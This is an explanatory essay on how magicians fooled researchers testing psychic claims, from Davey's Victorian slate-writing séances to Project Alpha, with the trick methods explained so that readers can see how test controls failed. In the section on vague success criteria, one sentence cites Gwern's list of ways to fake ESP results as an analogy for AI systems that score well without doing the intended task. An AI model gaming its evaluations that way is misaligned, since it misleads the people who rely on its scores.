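# Magicians deceiving scientists in tests of psychic claims

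## How psychic claims are tested and how a magician can defeat a test

Since the middle of the nineteenth century, scientists have tested people who say, or let others believe, that they have psychic powers. Some of them were magicians, or conjurors, who are skilled in creating false impressions by hidden ordinary means. In November 1979, two young magicians came separately to a new laboratory for psychical research at Washington University in St. Louis and presented themselves as psychics. According to the *Washington Post* report attached to the CIA's *Recent Adverse Publicity on Parapsychological Research* (1983), the scientists watched them bend forks over dinner on the first night, accepted their story and began testing them. James Randi, a stage magician and prominent critic of psychic claims, had arranged the visit, which became known as Project Alpha.

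The laboratory's director, Peter Phillips, was a physicist and presumably knew much more about metal than his visitors did, but they knew how to bend a fork while someone was looking elsewhere. Such episodes raise the question of whether skill in one field protects a person against tricks from another.

### What a test looks like

Parapsychologists use scientific methods to study claimed psychic powers, mostly of two kinds. Extrasensory perception (ESP) is the claimed power to gain information without the known senses. Psychokinesis (PK) is the claimed power to move or change objects by thought alone.

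In an ESP test the claimant tries to name something hidden, such as a drawing in a sealed envelope or a card in another room. The best-known version comes from Duke University, where J. B. Rhine's group in the 1930s used a deck with five symbols. A person who guesses at random gets about one card in five right, so anyone can compare the score from a long run of guesses with the score expected by chance. In one Duke experiment Lucien Warner and Mildred Raible locked a subject in a room away from the cards and went through the 25-card deck ten times. The subject got 93 of the 250 cards right, while random guessing would average 50, with a standard deviation of a little over 6.

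The statistics rule out chance, but they do not rule out a code or a doctored deck. The subject had a switch that worked a signal light outside the room, and critics later pointed out that she could have varied the length of the signal to request a particular symbol. Some symbols also came up far more often than they should have with good shuffling.

A PK test needs a physical object and some way to tell whether it has changed. In the simplest form, the researcher measures a spoon or a key before and after the claimant concentrates on it. In a more elaborate version, the physicist John Hasted attached strain gauges, which detect very slight bending, to pieces of metal and recorded signals while his subjects, many of them children, kept their hands off. Psi Encyclopedia's *Metal-Bending Research*, a source sympathetic to psychic claims, lists dummy gauges and video recording among his precautions.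 A dummy gauge can expose electrical interference, because a stray current should disturb both gauges.

PK is probably the harder of the two to protect against cheating, because the claimant usually sits within reach of the object. The CIA document takes this view of the St. Louis experiments, but its author had an interest in doing so, because the document defends ESP research that the US government was then funding.

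A control is a test condition that rules out an ordinary way of producing the result. Funnell (2025), in *Project Alpha*, describes how the two magicians produced a "ghost" on a Polaroid print by double exposure, having already used the camera to photograph one of their own faces. If the researchers had first taken a control photograph, the face would have appeared on that print instead of the next one. Each control blocks a particular method, so researchers have to think of the method before they can block it. For example, Warner and Raible's locked room kept the subject from peeking at the cards but did nothing about the light.

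### Effect and method

Magicians distinguish the effect, which is what the audience believes happened, from the method, which is what the magician did to make them believe it. In *Teller Reveals His Secrets*, Teller, the silent half of the stage duo Penn & Teller, explains a card trick in these two parts. The effect is that a spectator freely picks a card, names it, and then finds it in the magician's shoe. The method starts long before the spectator arrives, when Teller buys 18 decks and builds from them a single deck containing only three different cards. He hides one of the three in each shoe and the third in his wallet. The spectator glimpses a few different faces and assumes the deck is ordinary. While the spectator is busy with the shoe, Teller swaps the prepared deck for a normal one with those three cards missing and leaves it where a curious person will pick it up and check.

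Nothing in the effect reveals the method. A spectator trying to catch Teller would probably watch his hands at the moment of choice, when he is doing nothing deceptive with them. Magicians use the word "misdirection" for steering attention, memory or reasoning away from the method. In Smithsonian's *Teller Speaks on the Enduring Appeal of Magic*, Teller defines it broadly, as anything that stops the audience from drawing a straight line from the illusion to the method.

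Researchers can also be fooled when they test carefully for the wrong method. Randi liked to tell of a phone call he received around 1990 from a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. The physicist said the lab might vouch for the psychokinetic powers of a man who could make a matchbox rise on end while it lay on the back of his hand. According to Live Science's *Magician to Scientists*, the physicists bought 24 matchboxes at a grocery store and picked one with a random number generator. They studied it under different kinds of light, weighed it to within a few micrograms and searched it for magnets and threads. The man could still make it rise. He was pinching a fold of skin into the drawer of the box, a trick that Randi found in a children's book and faxed to the laboratory. The story rests on Randi's account, and he had a point to make with it. If it is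 accurate, the physicists examined the matchbox thoroughly but missed what the man was doing with his hand.

### Four openings

A magician who wants to beat a test looks for one of four things, any of which may be enough: a chance to handle the objects, a chance to change the procedure, a moment when no one thinks the test has begun, or a definition of success vague enough to be settled after the results are in.

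The most obvious way to defeat a test is to handle the objects. A person who can touch a spoon can bend it by hand, and a person who can touch two spoons may be able to make one seem to bend by switching them. In St. Louis the researchers identified their specimens with paper tags on loops of string, and the magicians switched the tags after the measurements so that an object seemed to have changed shape. Randi had warned Phillips in advance against putting out more than one object at a time, according to The Skeptic's Dictionary's *Project Alpha*.

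A magician can deceive investigators even when they are allowed to handle the objects. Teller describes how David Abbott, an Omaha magician, made a five-ounce golden ball float around his parlour in 1907. Abbott then left a heavy duplicate on a bookshelf, apparently by oversight, for his guests to find. They crept over, lifted it and found it much too heavy for a thread to hold.

A claimant may ask to change the procedure by taking a break, moving to a different room, using another spoon or having fewer sceptics present. A researcher who thinks psychic powers may be real but delicate has some reason to agree. Randi told Phillips that such capricious demands might create exactly the conditions a cheat needs, and that he should not let subjects run the experiment.

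Lulu Hurst's stage act shows how much depends on who sets the terms of a test. In the 1880s Hurst, a teenager from Georgia, challenged two strong men to grip one end of a broomstick with their hands close together and push down her finger, which she held under the other end, but they could not. Randi explains in an essay for Skeptic that she won by leverage, because hands held close together at one end of a long stick exert very little force at the other. Hurst chose where everyone stood and who did the pushing. Randi notes that the audience might have spotted her advantage if she had used her finger to move the stick.

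Magicians can also exploit timing by acting before anyone expects a trick. Carpenter, in *Going Mental*, an interview with one of the two Project Alpha magicians, observes that a spectator who expects a card trick immediately stares at the performer's hands. Without an announcement, people do not know to look for a trick. In Scientific American's *Skeptic Debunks Spoon-Bending and Fosters World Peace*, a sceptic recalls a fellow passenger on a cruise describing a spoon-bending that he could explain only as paranormal. While the man was talking, the sceptic slid a spoon off the table and bent it underneath. The passenger thought they were just having a conversation. Dinner on the first night in St. Louis gave the magicians the same advantage, because no test protocol covered it.

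A test can also fail without any sleight of hand if nobody has defined success beforehand. Gwern's *Hacking Smartphone ESP Apps* lists ways a performer could seem psychic on a stranger's phone, using an app that hides a target behind one square in a grid. Many of them need no access to the software. The performer can call the early misses a warm-up and the later hits the test, or stop as soon as the score looks good. He can also watch several patterns at once (the longest streak, the overall rate, the corner squares) and announce whichever one came out well, a fault that critics of parapsychology call multiple end points. Gwern intends the list partly as an analogy for AI systems that earn a high score without doing the task their designers had in mind.

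Randi used a contract to close this last loophole in his own prize tests. Under the terms he described in the Skeptical Inquirer (1982), the claimant stated the claim clearly and both sides agreed to all the conditions before the test. They also agreed on any judges the test needed, and an impartial party held the $10,000 cheque until the result was known.

### Why scientific training may not help

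In the Skeptic essay, Randi explains why able scientists miss tricks. He points out that a bacterium or a crystal makes no effort to deceive the person studying it, but a human being with a motive certainly will. Most scientific training involves subjects that don't try to deceive. Experimenters learn to deal with noise, faulty instruments and their own wishful thinking, none of which adapts to a new precaution. A cheat does adapt, and if the researcher locks the door, the cheat works before it closes. Randi concludes that seeing through a trick depends largely on specialised knowledge of how people mislead one another, and little on intelligence or academic preparation. He told an audience at the New York Academy of Sciences that people miss tricks because "it is not their specialty".

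Randi thought scientists could learn to think about deception, and that once they had the knack they would keep it. In *James Randi on Magicians and the Security Mindset*, the security expert Schneier (2012) quotes a version of this argument in which Randi names Ray Hyman and Richard Wiseman as rare people who are both scientists and magicians.

The argument is plausible, but it also suits a magician who wants laboratories to consult magicians. Randi's stories are about scientists who were fooled, because a physicist who saw the skin in the matchbox drawer would never have telephoned him. Even if the argument is sound, it shows only that scientific training gives no special protection. Showing that scientists are easier to fool than other people would require experiments in which scientists and non-scientists face the same trick.

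One of Teller's principles is to make the secret more trouble than the trick seems worth. A trick will fool you, he says, if it takes more time, money and practice than you or any sane onlooker would invest. He and Penn Jillette once produced 500 live cockroaches from a top hat on David Letterman's desk, after weeks of preparation. They hired an entomologist, who supplied slow-moving cockroaches and taught the two men to pick them up without screaming, and they built a secret compartment out of foam-core, one of the few materials cockroaches cannot cling to.

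Someone who designs controls has to guess how a subject might cheat, and naturally considers only methods that a reasonable person would bother with. Performers will put in far more effort than that. Steve Shaw, one of the Project Alpha pair, told Carpenter that as a teenager he bent so many forks, which his classmates stole for him, that the high school changed to plastic cutlery. Few physicists would imagine that anyone had practiced that much. Such effort is only sometimes necessary, however. The matchbox trick takes a few minutes to learn, and it fooled observers who did not know it.

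### How much each case can prove

No one has reliably reproduced a psychic power under adequate controls. In an early laboratory programme that began at Stanford in 1911, John Coover ran about 10,000 experiments and found nothing beyond chance. When Rhine took precautions in answer to his critics, he stopped finding high scorers. Staff at Phillips's laboratory also saw no psychic effects once they imposed strict controls on the two magicians. Some parapsychologists still think the evidence supports their view, but they have not found an effect that an outside laboratory can expect to reproduce by following instructions.

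That record makes trickery or error the likely explanation for almost any striking demonstration. It does not establish which trick was used or whether the researchers could have caught it, and some historical cases are much more useful than others for answering those questions.

Project Alpha was a planted deception, in which someone introduced a trick on purpose to see whether the investigators would detect it. In such a case, everyone eventually learns what really happened. Phillips himself writes in *The Project Alpha Papers*, an archive of articles about the affair, that his laboratory reported apparent PK when trickery had produced the effects (Storm and Phillips, 2015). The two sides agree that the effects were faked, but still argue about how far the researchers believed what they saw and how much the hoax proved.

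A confession is weaker evidence because it rests on the confessor's word, and people confess for money or out of spite as well as from conscience. It is much stronger when the confessor can demonstrate the method. The Fox sisters, whose rapping sounds had passed for messages from spirits since 1848, showed some two thousand people how they made them on 21 October 1888. The Skeptical Inquirer (1983) treats the matter as certain from that evening on. The demonstration showed that the sisters could produce raps by ordinary means. The claim that they had always done so still rested on their own account, though by then there was little reason to prefer another. Douglas Blackburn confessed in a series of published articles, which described how he and a partner had convinced members of the Society for Psychical Research, founded in London in 1882, that they could read minds. The Skeptic's Dictionary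 remarks that the details might never have come out without those articles.

When a performer has not admitted to trickery, critics have to infer the trick. They have often done so with Uri Geller, an Israeli performer who became famous in the 1970s for bending cutlery. After Geller bent a fork for a group of *Time* magazine editors, Randi, who had been sitting among them, did the same, explaining as he went how he thought Geller had managed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Psychic . . . and the Skeptic* (1991). Joseph Hanlon, who investigated the tests of Geller at the Stanford Research Institute in California, was at first inclined to believe in some of his powers. According to TIME's *New Flap Over Uri*, he eventually cited a "mass of circumstantial evidence" that Geller was simply a good magician.

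Hanlon was very probably right. But a magician who repeats an effect shows only that an ordinary method can produce it, and the original performer may have used a different one. This is a serious gap, because nobody has established the original method, and without it we can't tell which precautions would have worked or exactly what a trained observer overlooked.

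## Victorian deceptions that were planned, caught or confessed

Samuel John Davey, an amateur magician in Victorian England, left a record of both his effects and his methods, whereas Geller's critics know the effect but have to guess the method. In 1886 Davey gave fake séances to educated people and asked them to write down what they had seen. Richard Hodgson, an investigator for the Society for Psychical Research, helped him compare their reports with what he had done, and the Society published the results in 1887. That paper and its 1892 sequel are in *The Mal-Observation Report* by Hodgson and Davey (2026), a new edition by Matthew Tompkins, a psychologist and magician.

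Davey specialised in slate-writing, which the American medium Henry Slade had made famous. The medium and a sitter (someone attending a séance) hold a school slate, with a crumb of chalk or pencil on it, against the underside of a table. They hear scratching, then pull out the slate and find a message, supposedly from a spirit.

### A believer learns the trick

Davey started as a believer. In June 1884 he visited the medium William Eglinton, could explain the writing on the slates only as the work of spirits, and sent favourable reports of his sittings to the periodical *Light*. That September he tried slate-writing alone in his library. He held two slates together for a few minutes and found the word "Beware" written across one of them. He was convinced that he had examined both slates first, and he took the next train to London to show a friend. Some of his friends had written the word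 as a hoax while he was out.

In January 1885 a companion told Davey about seeing Eglinton imitate the sound of writing. Davey began to buy tricks and practise them on acquaintances. They described his performances as emphatically as he had once described Eglinton's, and nearly everything they said about the conditions was wrong.

Hodgson had learned a similar lesson in India, where he watched a juggler perform a trick he knew, making coins jump about on the ground outside a hotel. An officer in the audience bent down to put a coin of his own with the others, but the juggler took it from his fingers and laid it down himself, as the trick required. At dinner the officer said that he had placed the coin. His wife thought the juggler had done it, but the officer insisted and asked Hodgson to back him up. Hodgson supposed that the officer had briefly noticed the juggler's hand, and that his idea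 of himself putting down the coin had then replaced the memory. Without that detail, the officer could not have worked out the trick.

### What the sitters knew

Hodgson chose many of the sitters himself. He wanted educated people who would write a detailed account soon afterwards, and he got businessmen, university men, electrical engineers, lawyers and teachers, along with one professional conjuror. They usually did not learn that they had seen tricks until after handing in their reports.

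Davey used the name "David Clifford", followed a medium's usual routine and refused to explain the results, but he did not claim to be in touch with spirits. He often said that spirits had nothing to do with the results, and he urged people to guard against trickery. When one man put a locked slate in the tail of his coat, Davey warned that he would take it out and write on it if he got the chance. Later that evening the man was so impressed by writing on a different slate that he forgot about the locked one until the others reminded him where it was.

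Davey thought a professional medium had an easier job than he did. A medium who feared a watchful sitter could produce nothing that evening, and could also play on people's feelings with messages from dead relatives, which Davey was unwilling to fake.

The 1887 paper contains detailed reports from at least fifteen slate-writing sittings, some shorter statements, and three accounts of a séance in the dark at which a bearded man in a turban seemed to leave through the ceiling. Davey left out six reports. Two were by Eleanor Sidgwick, a leading member of the Society who already knew a good deal about his tricks, and one was by Hodgson. Two other writers did not want theirs published, and a third would agree only if his account was correct. With sitters chosen this way, the paper can show that honest, intelligent people make certain mistakes, but not how common those mistakes are.

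The notes used to check the sitters' reports also depend on memory, a problem that modern séance experiments can solve with a camera. Hodgson attended several sittings posing as an ordinary guest, watched Davey's hands at the critical moments and made notes within about a week or two. Davey annotated other reports, in one case eleven days after the event. Hodgson admits in places that he cannot remember a detail, and he and Davey disagreed about when Davey had turned over a pair of slates. Still, they knew which moments mattered, and Davey knew that he had written the messages.

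### One report, line by line

Hodgson distinguished what a witness never saw from what a witness saw but later misremembered. He described four errors of the second kind, any of which could make an easy trick look impossible. In his example, a witness says he examined a slate just before writing appeared on it. The witness may never have examined it, which Hodgson called interpolation. He may have examined it less thoroughly than he now believes (substitution), or at another point in the evening (transposition). Or he may have examined it exactly as he says but forgotten something that happened between the examination and the writing (omission).

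A sitting on 10 September 1886 includes examples of nearly all of them. A member of the Council of the American Society for Psychical Research came to Hodgson's rooms in London with his wife and their nineteen-year-old daughter, who appear in the paper as Mr., Mrs. and Miss Y. Mr. Y. knew he would be watching a conjuror. His daughter found out before she wrote her report, and Mrs. Y. only after she had written hers. The table follows Mrs. Y.'s report of the evening.

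| What Mrs. Y. wrote | What the other evidence shows | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| She watched the two hands holding the slate under the table, and neither moved in the least. | The hands did not stay still. Davey did part of the trick while her daughter was holding the other end. | Unseen |
| After a few questions they heard scratching, drew out the slate and found "Yes". | They had already taken the slate out more than once. Davey prepared the trick as he put it back, before the daughter took hold again. | Forgotten |
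| The same result came two or three times. | According to Miss Y., the second answer was a date for the family's voyage home, and it was wrong. | Forgotten |
| Davey left the room to rest before the writing appeared in his locked slate. | He left later, before a message in coloured chalk. Mrs. Y. noticed this mistake herself when she read her report over. | Reordered |
| Her hand or her daughter's was on the locked slate without a second's break. | Neither of them guarded it continuously. | Added |
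| The message in the locked slate quoted every page that anyone had thought of. | It quoted nothing from page 1, her daughter's choice. | Added |
| The family put two of their own slates together for the coloured chalk. | Davey put them together. | Added |

Most of these errors make the conditions sound stricter or the result more impressive. Mrs. Y. was also wrong about some of the things she was most certain of. For example, she wrote that she was "perfectly confident" her hand had never left the slates.

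The locked-slate message was meant to quote a book that Miss Y. had picked from the shelves. All three members of the family wrote that Davey stayed away from the bookcase while she picked it. Hodgson thought that Davey had walked over with her and waved his hand as he asked her to choose, and Davey confirmed it. This gave Davey a chance to influence her choice. Hodgson guessed that Miss Y. had confused this occasion with an earlier one, when Davey did stay by the table. After the writing appeared, her father had asked whether she went to the bookcase alone, and she had said yes. The three reports probably agree because of that conversation, in which case they all rest on Miss Y.'s memory.

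The message was less accurate than Mrs. Y. made it sound. Mr. Y. had thought of page 8, line 8, but the message contained some words from page 3, line 8. Davey said that the powers often confused a 3 with an 8. Mrs. Y. accepted this and called the test perfect, although nobody had agreed beforehand that page 3 would count.

Mr. Y. knew about the trickery but was also an unreliable witness. At the end of the evening, pieces of chalk moved about under an upturned tumbler and left marks on a slate. Mrs. Y. described several pieces moving and a cross in two colours. Mr. Y. saw only the red piece move and thought the marks hardly resembled the cross his daughter had drawn. Hodgson, who had seen other pieces move and thought the cross was clear enough, concluded that Mrs. Y. had exaggerated what happened and Mr. Y. had played it down.

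The most careful witness was probably a Mr. Padshah, who had sat with Eglinton and come away unconvinced. Before his sitting with Davey, he suggested producing his first name, Boorzu, which no one else in the room knew, as a good test. Davey scrawled "Books" on a slate to introduce a trick with a book, and Padshah read it as "Boorz".

Padshah also dismissed as "contemptible" the theory that Davey had written on the locked slate while Padshah's attention was elsewhere. Hodgson told him afterwards that this was what had happened, and after some effort Padshah remembered the moment. By November he had forgotten it again, and he wrote to Hodgson suggesting that Davey had written on the slate at a different moment, when Padshah had in fact been carrying it himself. Padshah had evidently seen enough to reconstruct the opportunity, so his case supports Hodgson's view that poor memory did more damage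 to these reports than poor eyesight.

### Conjurors who did not know this trick

Davey also fooled a well-known professional conjuror whose own show included exposures of spiritualist frauds. On 13 September 1886 the conjuror signed a statement that he could see "no explanation by trickery" for what Davey had done. The Cambridge philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought he had worked out when and how Davey opened the locked slate, until Davey showed him that he had used a completely different method.

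The American stage magician Harry Kellar saw Eglinton in Calcutta in 1882 and declared that, if he could trust his senses, the slate-writing was not the result of trickery. He seems to have studied slate-writing after that, because by 1885 he was offering to duplicate any medium's performance after seeing it three times. Spiritualists kept quoting his earlier opinion.

Davey concluded that the opinion of a conjuror who had not learned this branch of magic was worth little. His evidence is weak, since it comes only from a few anecdotes and one man who asked him not to print his name. But it suggests that a general knowledge of magic, let alone of science, may not be enough to protect people from a specialized trick.

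### Wallace's objection

Alfred Russel Wallace, who had discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, was one of the most eminent spiritualists in Britain. He had argued that physicists, doctors, lawyers and businessmen had tested the phenomena, and had all either given up baffled or become converts. After watching a conjuring show by a stage performer called Dr. Lynn in 1877, he was willing to believe that spirits were at work in it, and he challenged anyone who thought it was all juggling to say exactly how it differed from what mediums did.

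Davey kept his methods secret, which made it easier for Wallace to dispute that he had used only tricks. Hodgson defended the secrecy on the ground that revealing the methods would only lead mediums to invent new ones. Davey confided in just a few people, including Angelo Lewis, who wrote books on magic as "Professor Hoffmann" and certified that Davey used perfectly natural means. Wallace did not accept this, and suggested that Davey might have been a real medium as well as a conjuror, and that he had passed off some genuine phenomena as tricks.

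A performer can hardly answer that charge by performing again, because a believer can explain the next demonstration the same way. He can only explain how he does it. Davey had died of typhoid at 27, according to the Encyclopedia.com entry *Davey, S. T. (1864-1891)*, so Hodgson published Davey's methods in 1892 to assure readers that nothing supernatural had been involved.

In *The Late Mr. S. J. Davey's Experiments*, an 1893 letter to the Society's journal, Wallace conceded that Davey had been a very clever conjuror with rare natural gifts. But he now said the important question was whether Davey's methods could explain most or all of the slate-writing of professional mediums. Hodgson replied that it would be hard to misunderstand the experiment more badly. He and Davey had set out to learn what honest, intelligent people write after watching a conjuror in private.

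Hodgson had the better argument. If people who watch a trick can describe it as something no trick could do, then a similar account of Eglinton does not rule out trickery, whatever method he used. This doesn't prove that Eglinton cheated, and Hodgson relied on other evidence to argue that he did.

Wallace's testimony about slate-writing is open to the same doubt. In a letter quoted by The Skeptic's Dictionary, he wrote that he had cleaned and tied up the slates himself, that his hand was on them throughout and that they never left his sight. Mrs. Y. had given much the same assurances. A second witness certified that Wallace's account was correct, but this is weaker support than it seems. Hodgson found that people who wrote separate accounts of a sitting never completely agreed, so he suspected that anyone who endorsed every word of another person's account had adjusted his own memory to fit.

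Davey never deceived Wallace. A later story counted Wallace among the sitters who had vouched for Davey's performance, but he replied that he had never met Davey.

### The Creery sisters

The Society's thought-reading tests of the same decade are a better guide than Davey's sittings to how well scientists could design controls, because the investigators, unlike Davey's sitters, could set the conditions themselves.

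The physicist William Barrett began testing the daughters of a clergyman named Creery in 1881. Typically one girl left the room while the others agreed on a card, an object or a name, then came back and tried to say what it was. That November the physicist Balfour Stewart and his colleague Alfred Hopkinson tested five sisters and the family's maidservant with playing cards, two-figure numbers and the names of towns. According to Psi Encyclopedia's *Creery Telepathy Experiments*, the girls did best with characters such as Bluebeard and Cinderella, which they got right every time. The new Society for Psychical Research made thought-transference its first project, and in April 1882 a committee of Barrett, Frederic Myers and Edmund Gurney tested the girls again.

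Some years later the investigators caught the sisters cheating. In card tests at Cambridge, one sister looked at a card and used a code to help another guess it. When they could see each other, she indicated the suit by the direction of her glance. When a screen stood between them, they signalled with coughs and the scrape of a foot. Gurney published the discovery, and one of the sisters also admitted to some signalling in the earlier experiments.

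After the screen blocked one way of signalling, the girls switched to another. It would have been simpler to make sure that no one in the family knew the answer. Some of the early trials may have met this condition. Barrett is supposed to have thought silently of sentences such as "Were you at the sale today?", which the girls then identified. If he really kept the sentences to himself, a code between the sisters could not explain this. But he might have given something away without realising it, and the account comes from an investigator who had watched these girls without discovering their code. The exposure shows that the controls failed in the Cambridge trials and in some earlier ones. The remaining successes are still unexplained, but there is much less reason to trust them.

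### Smith and Blackburn

The Society's next thought-readers were George Albert Smith, a young stage hypnotist from Brighton, and Douglas Blackburn, a journalist. In tests in 1882 and 1883, Blackburn looked at a drawing and Smith, blindfolded, tried to reproduce it. Psi Encyclopedia's *Smith and Blackburn Controversy* records that Myers and Gurney were especially impressed when Smith reproduced irregular shapes under close observation. Such shapes are hard to describe with a simple code of coughs and glances, so this looked like an advance on the Creery tests.

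More than twenty years later Blackburn announced that he and Smith had cheated, using a code for most tests. For the hardest one, he said, the investigators padded Smith's eyes, stopped his ears and covered him with blankets. Blackburn secretly copied the drawing onto a cigarette paper and hid it in the metal cap of a pencil. He then stumbled near Smith's chair. Smith called out that he had the image and reached for a pencil, and Blackburn gave him that one. Under the blankets Smith pushed up his blindfold and copied the drawing by the glow of a slate coated with luminous paint.

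Blackburn apparently believed Smith was dead, but Smith was alive and denied everything. Smith had a reason to deny it, because he had gone on to work for the Society as Gurney's secretary and an admission would have cast doubt on years of later research. Blackburn, for his part, had a newspaper story to sell. Psi Encyclopedia's *Smith and Blackburn* reports that the Society took Smith's side and argued in detail that Blackburn's tricks could not have worked under the conditions of the tests. The encyclopedia, which the Society publishes, also finds errors and improbabilities in the confession.

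Some of those objections may be right. A man describing a trick after so many years could easily confuse one evening with another, as Davey's sitters did within days. But the Society's defence also relies on witnesses' written descriptions of the conditions. If Blackburn was telling the truth, those witnesses missed the trick and had no reason to record that he stumbled or lent Smith a pencil.

Cheating is by far the most likely explanation, though the pair may not have used the cigarette paper. If Blackburn's account is true, the investigators blocked Smith's eyes and ears but left Blackburn free to walk over and hand him something. Even if Blackburn invented the details, the tests were weak because he knew the answer and was close enough to pass it on. Putting Smith in another room, with no way for Blackburn to reach or signal to him, would have prevented the trick even if the investigators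 had never thought of it.

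## Project Alpha: two young magicians in a university laboratory, 1979 to 1983

Project Alpha is much better documented than the Smith and Blackburn case, which left one confession, made more than twenty years late, and one denial. The two magicians, Steve Shaw and Michael Edwards, admitted the deception about six months after their last test. Randi said he had 388 documents on the project, and Phillips, the physicist they deceived, later assembled an archive of articles about it and added his own notes. Phillips accepts that they fooled him. The people involved still disagree about who thought of the hoax, how long the tests lasted and when Phillips asked for help.

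### A laboratory for metal-bending

In 1979 James S. McDonnell, the chairman of the aircraft company McDonnell Douglas, gave Washington University $500,000 to run a laboratory for the study of psychic powers for five years. Stanley Krippner, a psychologist who was president of the Parapsychological Association when the hoax came out, describes the negotiations before the gift in a 2016 review of Storm and Phillips. A committee of the university's scientists voted unanimously to refuse the offer. McDonnell then persuaded the chancellor to approach Phillips directly, and the physics department agreed to house the laboratory after a lively debate and a vote.

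Phillips had dabbled in parapsychology for about ten years, but he later wrote that he felt "unsuited" to direct the laboratory and wished the university had found "someone more upbeat". Krippner had advised McDonnell to choose one branch of parapsychology and study it in depth. Robert McConnell, the first president of the Parapsychological Association, suggested metal-bending. Phillips thought he was equipped for it by his background in physics and electronics, which would help him measure bent keys but had not taught him how people secretly bend them.

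The gift also attracted Randi's attention. Parapsychologists had often complained that they could not afford properly controlled experiments, and according to The Skeptic's Dictionary, Randi saw a chance to show that money was not their main problem. He may have overestimated the laboratory's funding. In an essay on the affair in Zetetic Scholar (1987), the journal's editor, Marcello Truzzi, points out that the gift came to only $100,000 a year, and that the university presumably kept a good part of it for overheads. Truzzi was a sociologist and amateur conjuror with friends on both sides of the dispute.

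### Two applicants and 22 letters

Phillips told the press that he would study psychokinetic metal-bending by children, and the laboratory announced that it was looking for subjects. Shaw, 18, and Edwards, 17, applied separately. (The *Washington Post* gave Edwards's age as 23 in March 1983, which would make him 19 or 20 when the tests began.) The Skeptic's Dictionary reports that the laboratory chose only these two from 300 applicants. Krippner puts the number at a few dozen. He remembers one of the magicians boasting to him about a pool of several hundred, so the larger figure may have come from the magicians.

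According to Psi Encyclopedia's *James Randi*, in 1980 Randi persuaded the two teenagers to take part, aiming eventually to get parapsychology laboratories around the world to test them. The date is wrong, since both had reached St. Louis by November 1979. According to the prologue to Storm and Phillips, the magicians suggested the hoax to Randi. This is more likely, because Shaw had been presenting himself as a psychic since 1977, before he met Randi.

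Randi gave them one rule. If anyone asked directly whether they were faking, they had to admit it at once.

Meanwhile Randi wrote to Phillips, offering to help him catch cheats. Besides the warnings about stray objects and changes of procedure, he advised Phillips to have a magician in the room and volunteered to come at his own expense. Phillips answered that he was confident he could run proper experiments without Randi. A colleague later explained that Phillips saw Randi as a showman, not an unprejudiced critic. Randi kept writing, and sent 22 letters to the people he was hoaxing, according to the *Post* story reprinted with the CIA paper. For Christmas 1980 he sent Phillips a card showing himself in a Santa Claus cap, with the message "You'd better watch out".

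Phillips says in his notes to Storm and Phillips that only one of Randi's letters told him explicitly that Shaw and Edwards were frauds, and that it came after he had asked for advice. This is a fair reply to anyone who claims that Randi told him everything and he ignored it. But Phillips could have followed the advice without knowing they were frauds, since marking each spoon permanently would have been sensible with any subject.

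Phillips started informally because he did not want to dismiss a real effect too early, and he planned to impose strict controls later if the first results looked promising. Krippner quotes a letter in which Randi himself recommended beginning with "essentially loose controls" and tightening them gradually. This can work if the researcher treats the early sessions as practice and draws no conclusions from them. Phillips found that hard, and he told the *Post* that at one point he was "80 percent sure" the young men's powers were real.

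### How the tricks worked

Krippner counts 13 sessions during three visits in this informal period. The experiments took more than 120 hours in total according to the *Post* story, more than 160 according to The Skeptic's Dictionary, and about five weeks of laboratory time by the CIA paper's estimate. Thirteen sessions would have to average more than nine hours each to reach even 120 hours, so the totals probably include the later tests under strict controls.

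Switching the paper tags on the spoons took almost no skill. The magician complained that the tags got in his way, took them off, and later put two of them back on the wrong spoons. Scratching a number into each spoon would have prevented this, and so would allowing only one spoon on the table at a time.

When they needed a spoon that was really bent, one of them would drop a spoon into his lap and bend it there with one hand while holding everyone's attention with another spoon above the table. Randi's rule about single objects would have made this much harder too. A researcher could also have required both hands to stay in sight.

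The laboratory's first report describes a more impressive test with keys. In Phillips's first session with Edwards, he and three other people each held several straight keys in a closed fist. Edwards concentrated, and when each hand opened, one of its keys was bent. The report states that Edwards "was never allowed contact with the keys". Edwards told the *Post* that he had simply picked the keys up and bent them when attention was elsewhere, presumably before they went into the fists. Anyone who had pressed his keys against a flat surface just before closing his hand would have noticed that one was already bent.

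Phillips later stressed that his report was cautiously worded, with phrases such as "apparent" psychokinesis. But the sentence about contact is unqualified, and it is false. Phillips was describing conditions he believed he had kept, much as Davey's sitters had done a century before. A reader who discounted all the report's claims about psychic powers would still have believed that Edwards never touched the keys.

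In another test the researchers laid a metal rod in a groove in a block of clear plastic, reasoning that a person could touch it there but not apply enough force to bend it. The magicians bent the rod before it went in. A slightly bent rod looks straight from one side, so they held it at that angle and laid it in the groove with the bend hidden. Then they stroked it, talked mystically and rolled it little by little until the bend came into view, so that it seemed to curve under their fingers. Rolling the rod across a tabletop beforehand would have exposed the trick, because a bent rod wobbles. A line of ink along the top would also have shown it turning.

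The block was a good control against bending the rod in the groove, but it did not prevent tampering before the rod was in place. The researchers had apparently not decided who should put it there.

For the ESP tests, the researchers stapled pictures inside specially insulated envelopes. They let the subject take an envelope into a quiet room, alone, to concentrate, and expected to detect any tampering when they examined it afterwards. In the room, the magician prised up the staples with his fingernails and looked at the picture. He then pushed the staples back through the same holes and pressed the ends flat against the table.

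Edwards once dropped a staple in the dark room and could not find it. He walked out thinking that his career as a psychic was over. Just before anyone opened the envelope, he asked to feel it once more. He pretended to concentrate, announced what the picture was and tore the envelope open himself, which destroyed the evidence of the missing staple. By his account, the researchers scored the trial as a success.

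The obvious precaution was to keep someone in the room with Edwards, but the inspection might have been enough by itself. It would have caught him that day if the researchers had insisted on carrying it out. They gave it up because he politely asked for something that seemed harmless, and would have been in a test of honest people.

Phillips also reported that both subjects seemed able to put streaks and blotches of light on photographic film. They lifted the lens cap and took pictures while the experimenter was looking away, and on another occasion Shaw spat on the lens. A researcher could have kept hold of the camera and compared the number of exposures with the number of trials.

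In the fuse tests, the subject concentrated on a small electrical fuse, and the researchers then passed a rising current through it to see when it would blow. After a little practice, the two seemed able to make a fuse blow at once. They did this by secretly swapping the good fuse for a burnt-out one hidden in the hand, which they gave to the experimenter. They also found that pressing on one end of a fuse in its holder produced odd readings, which the researchers took for a psychic effect. Accurate equipment could not prevent these tricks, so the researchers needed to mark the fuse, check that it still conducted just before the trial, and keep the subject's hands away from the holder.

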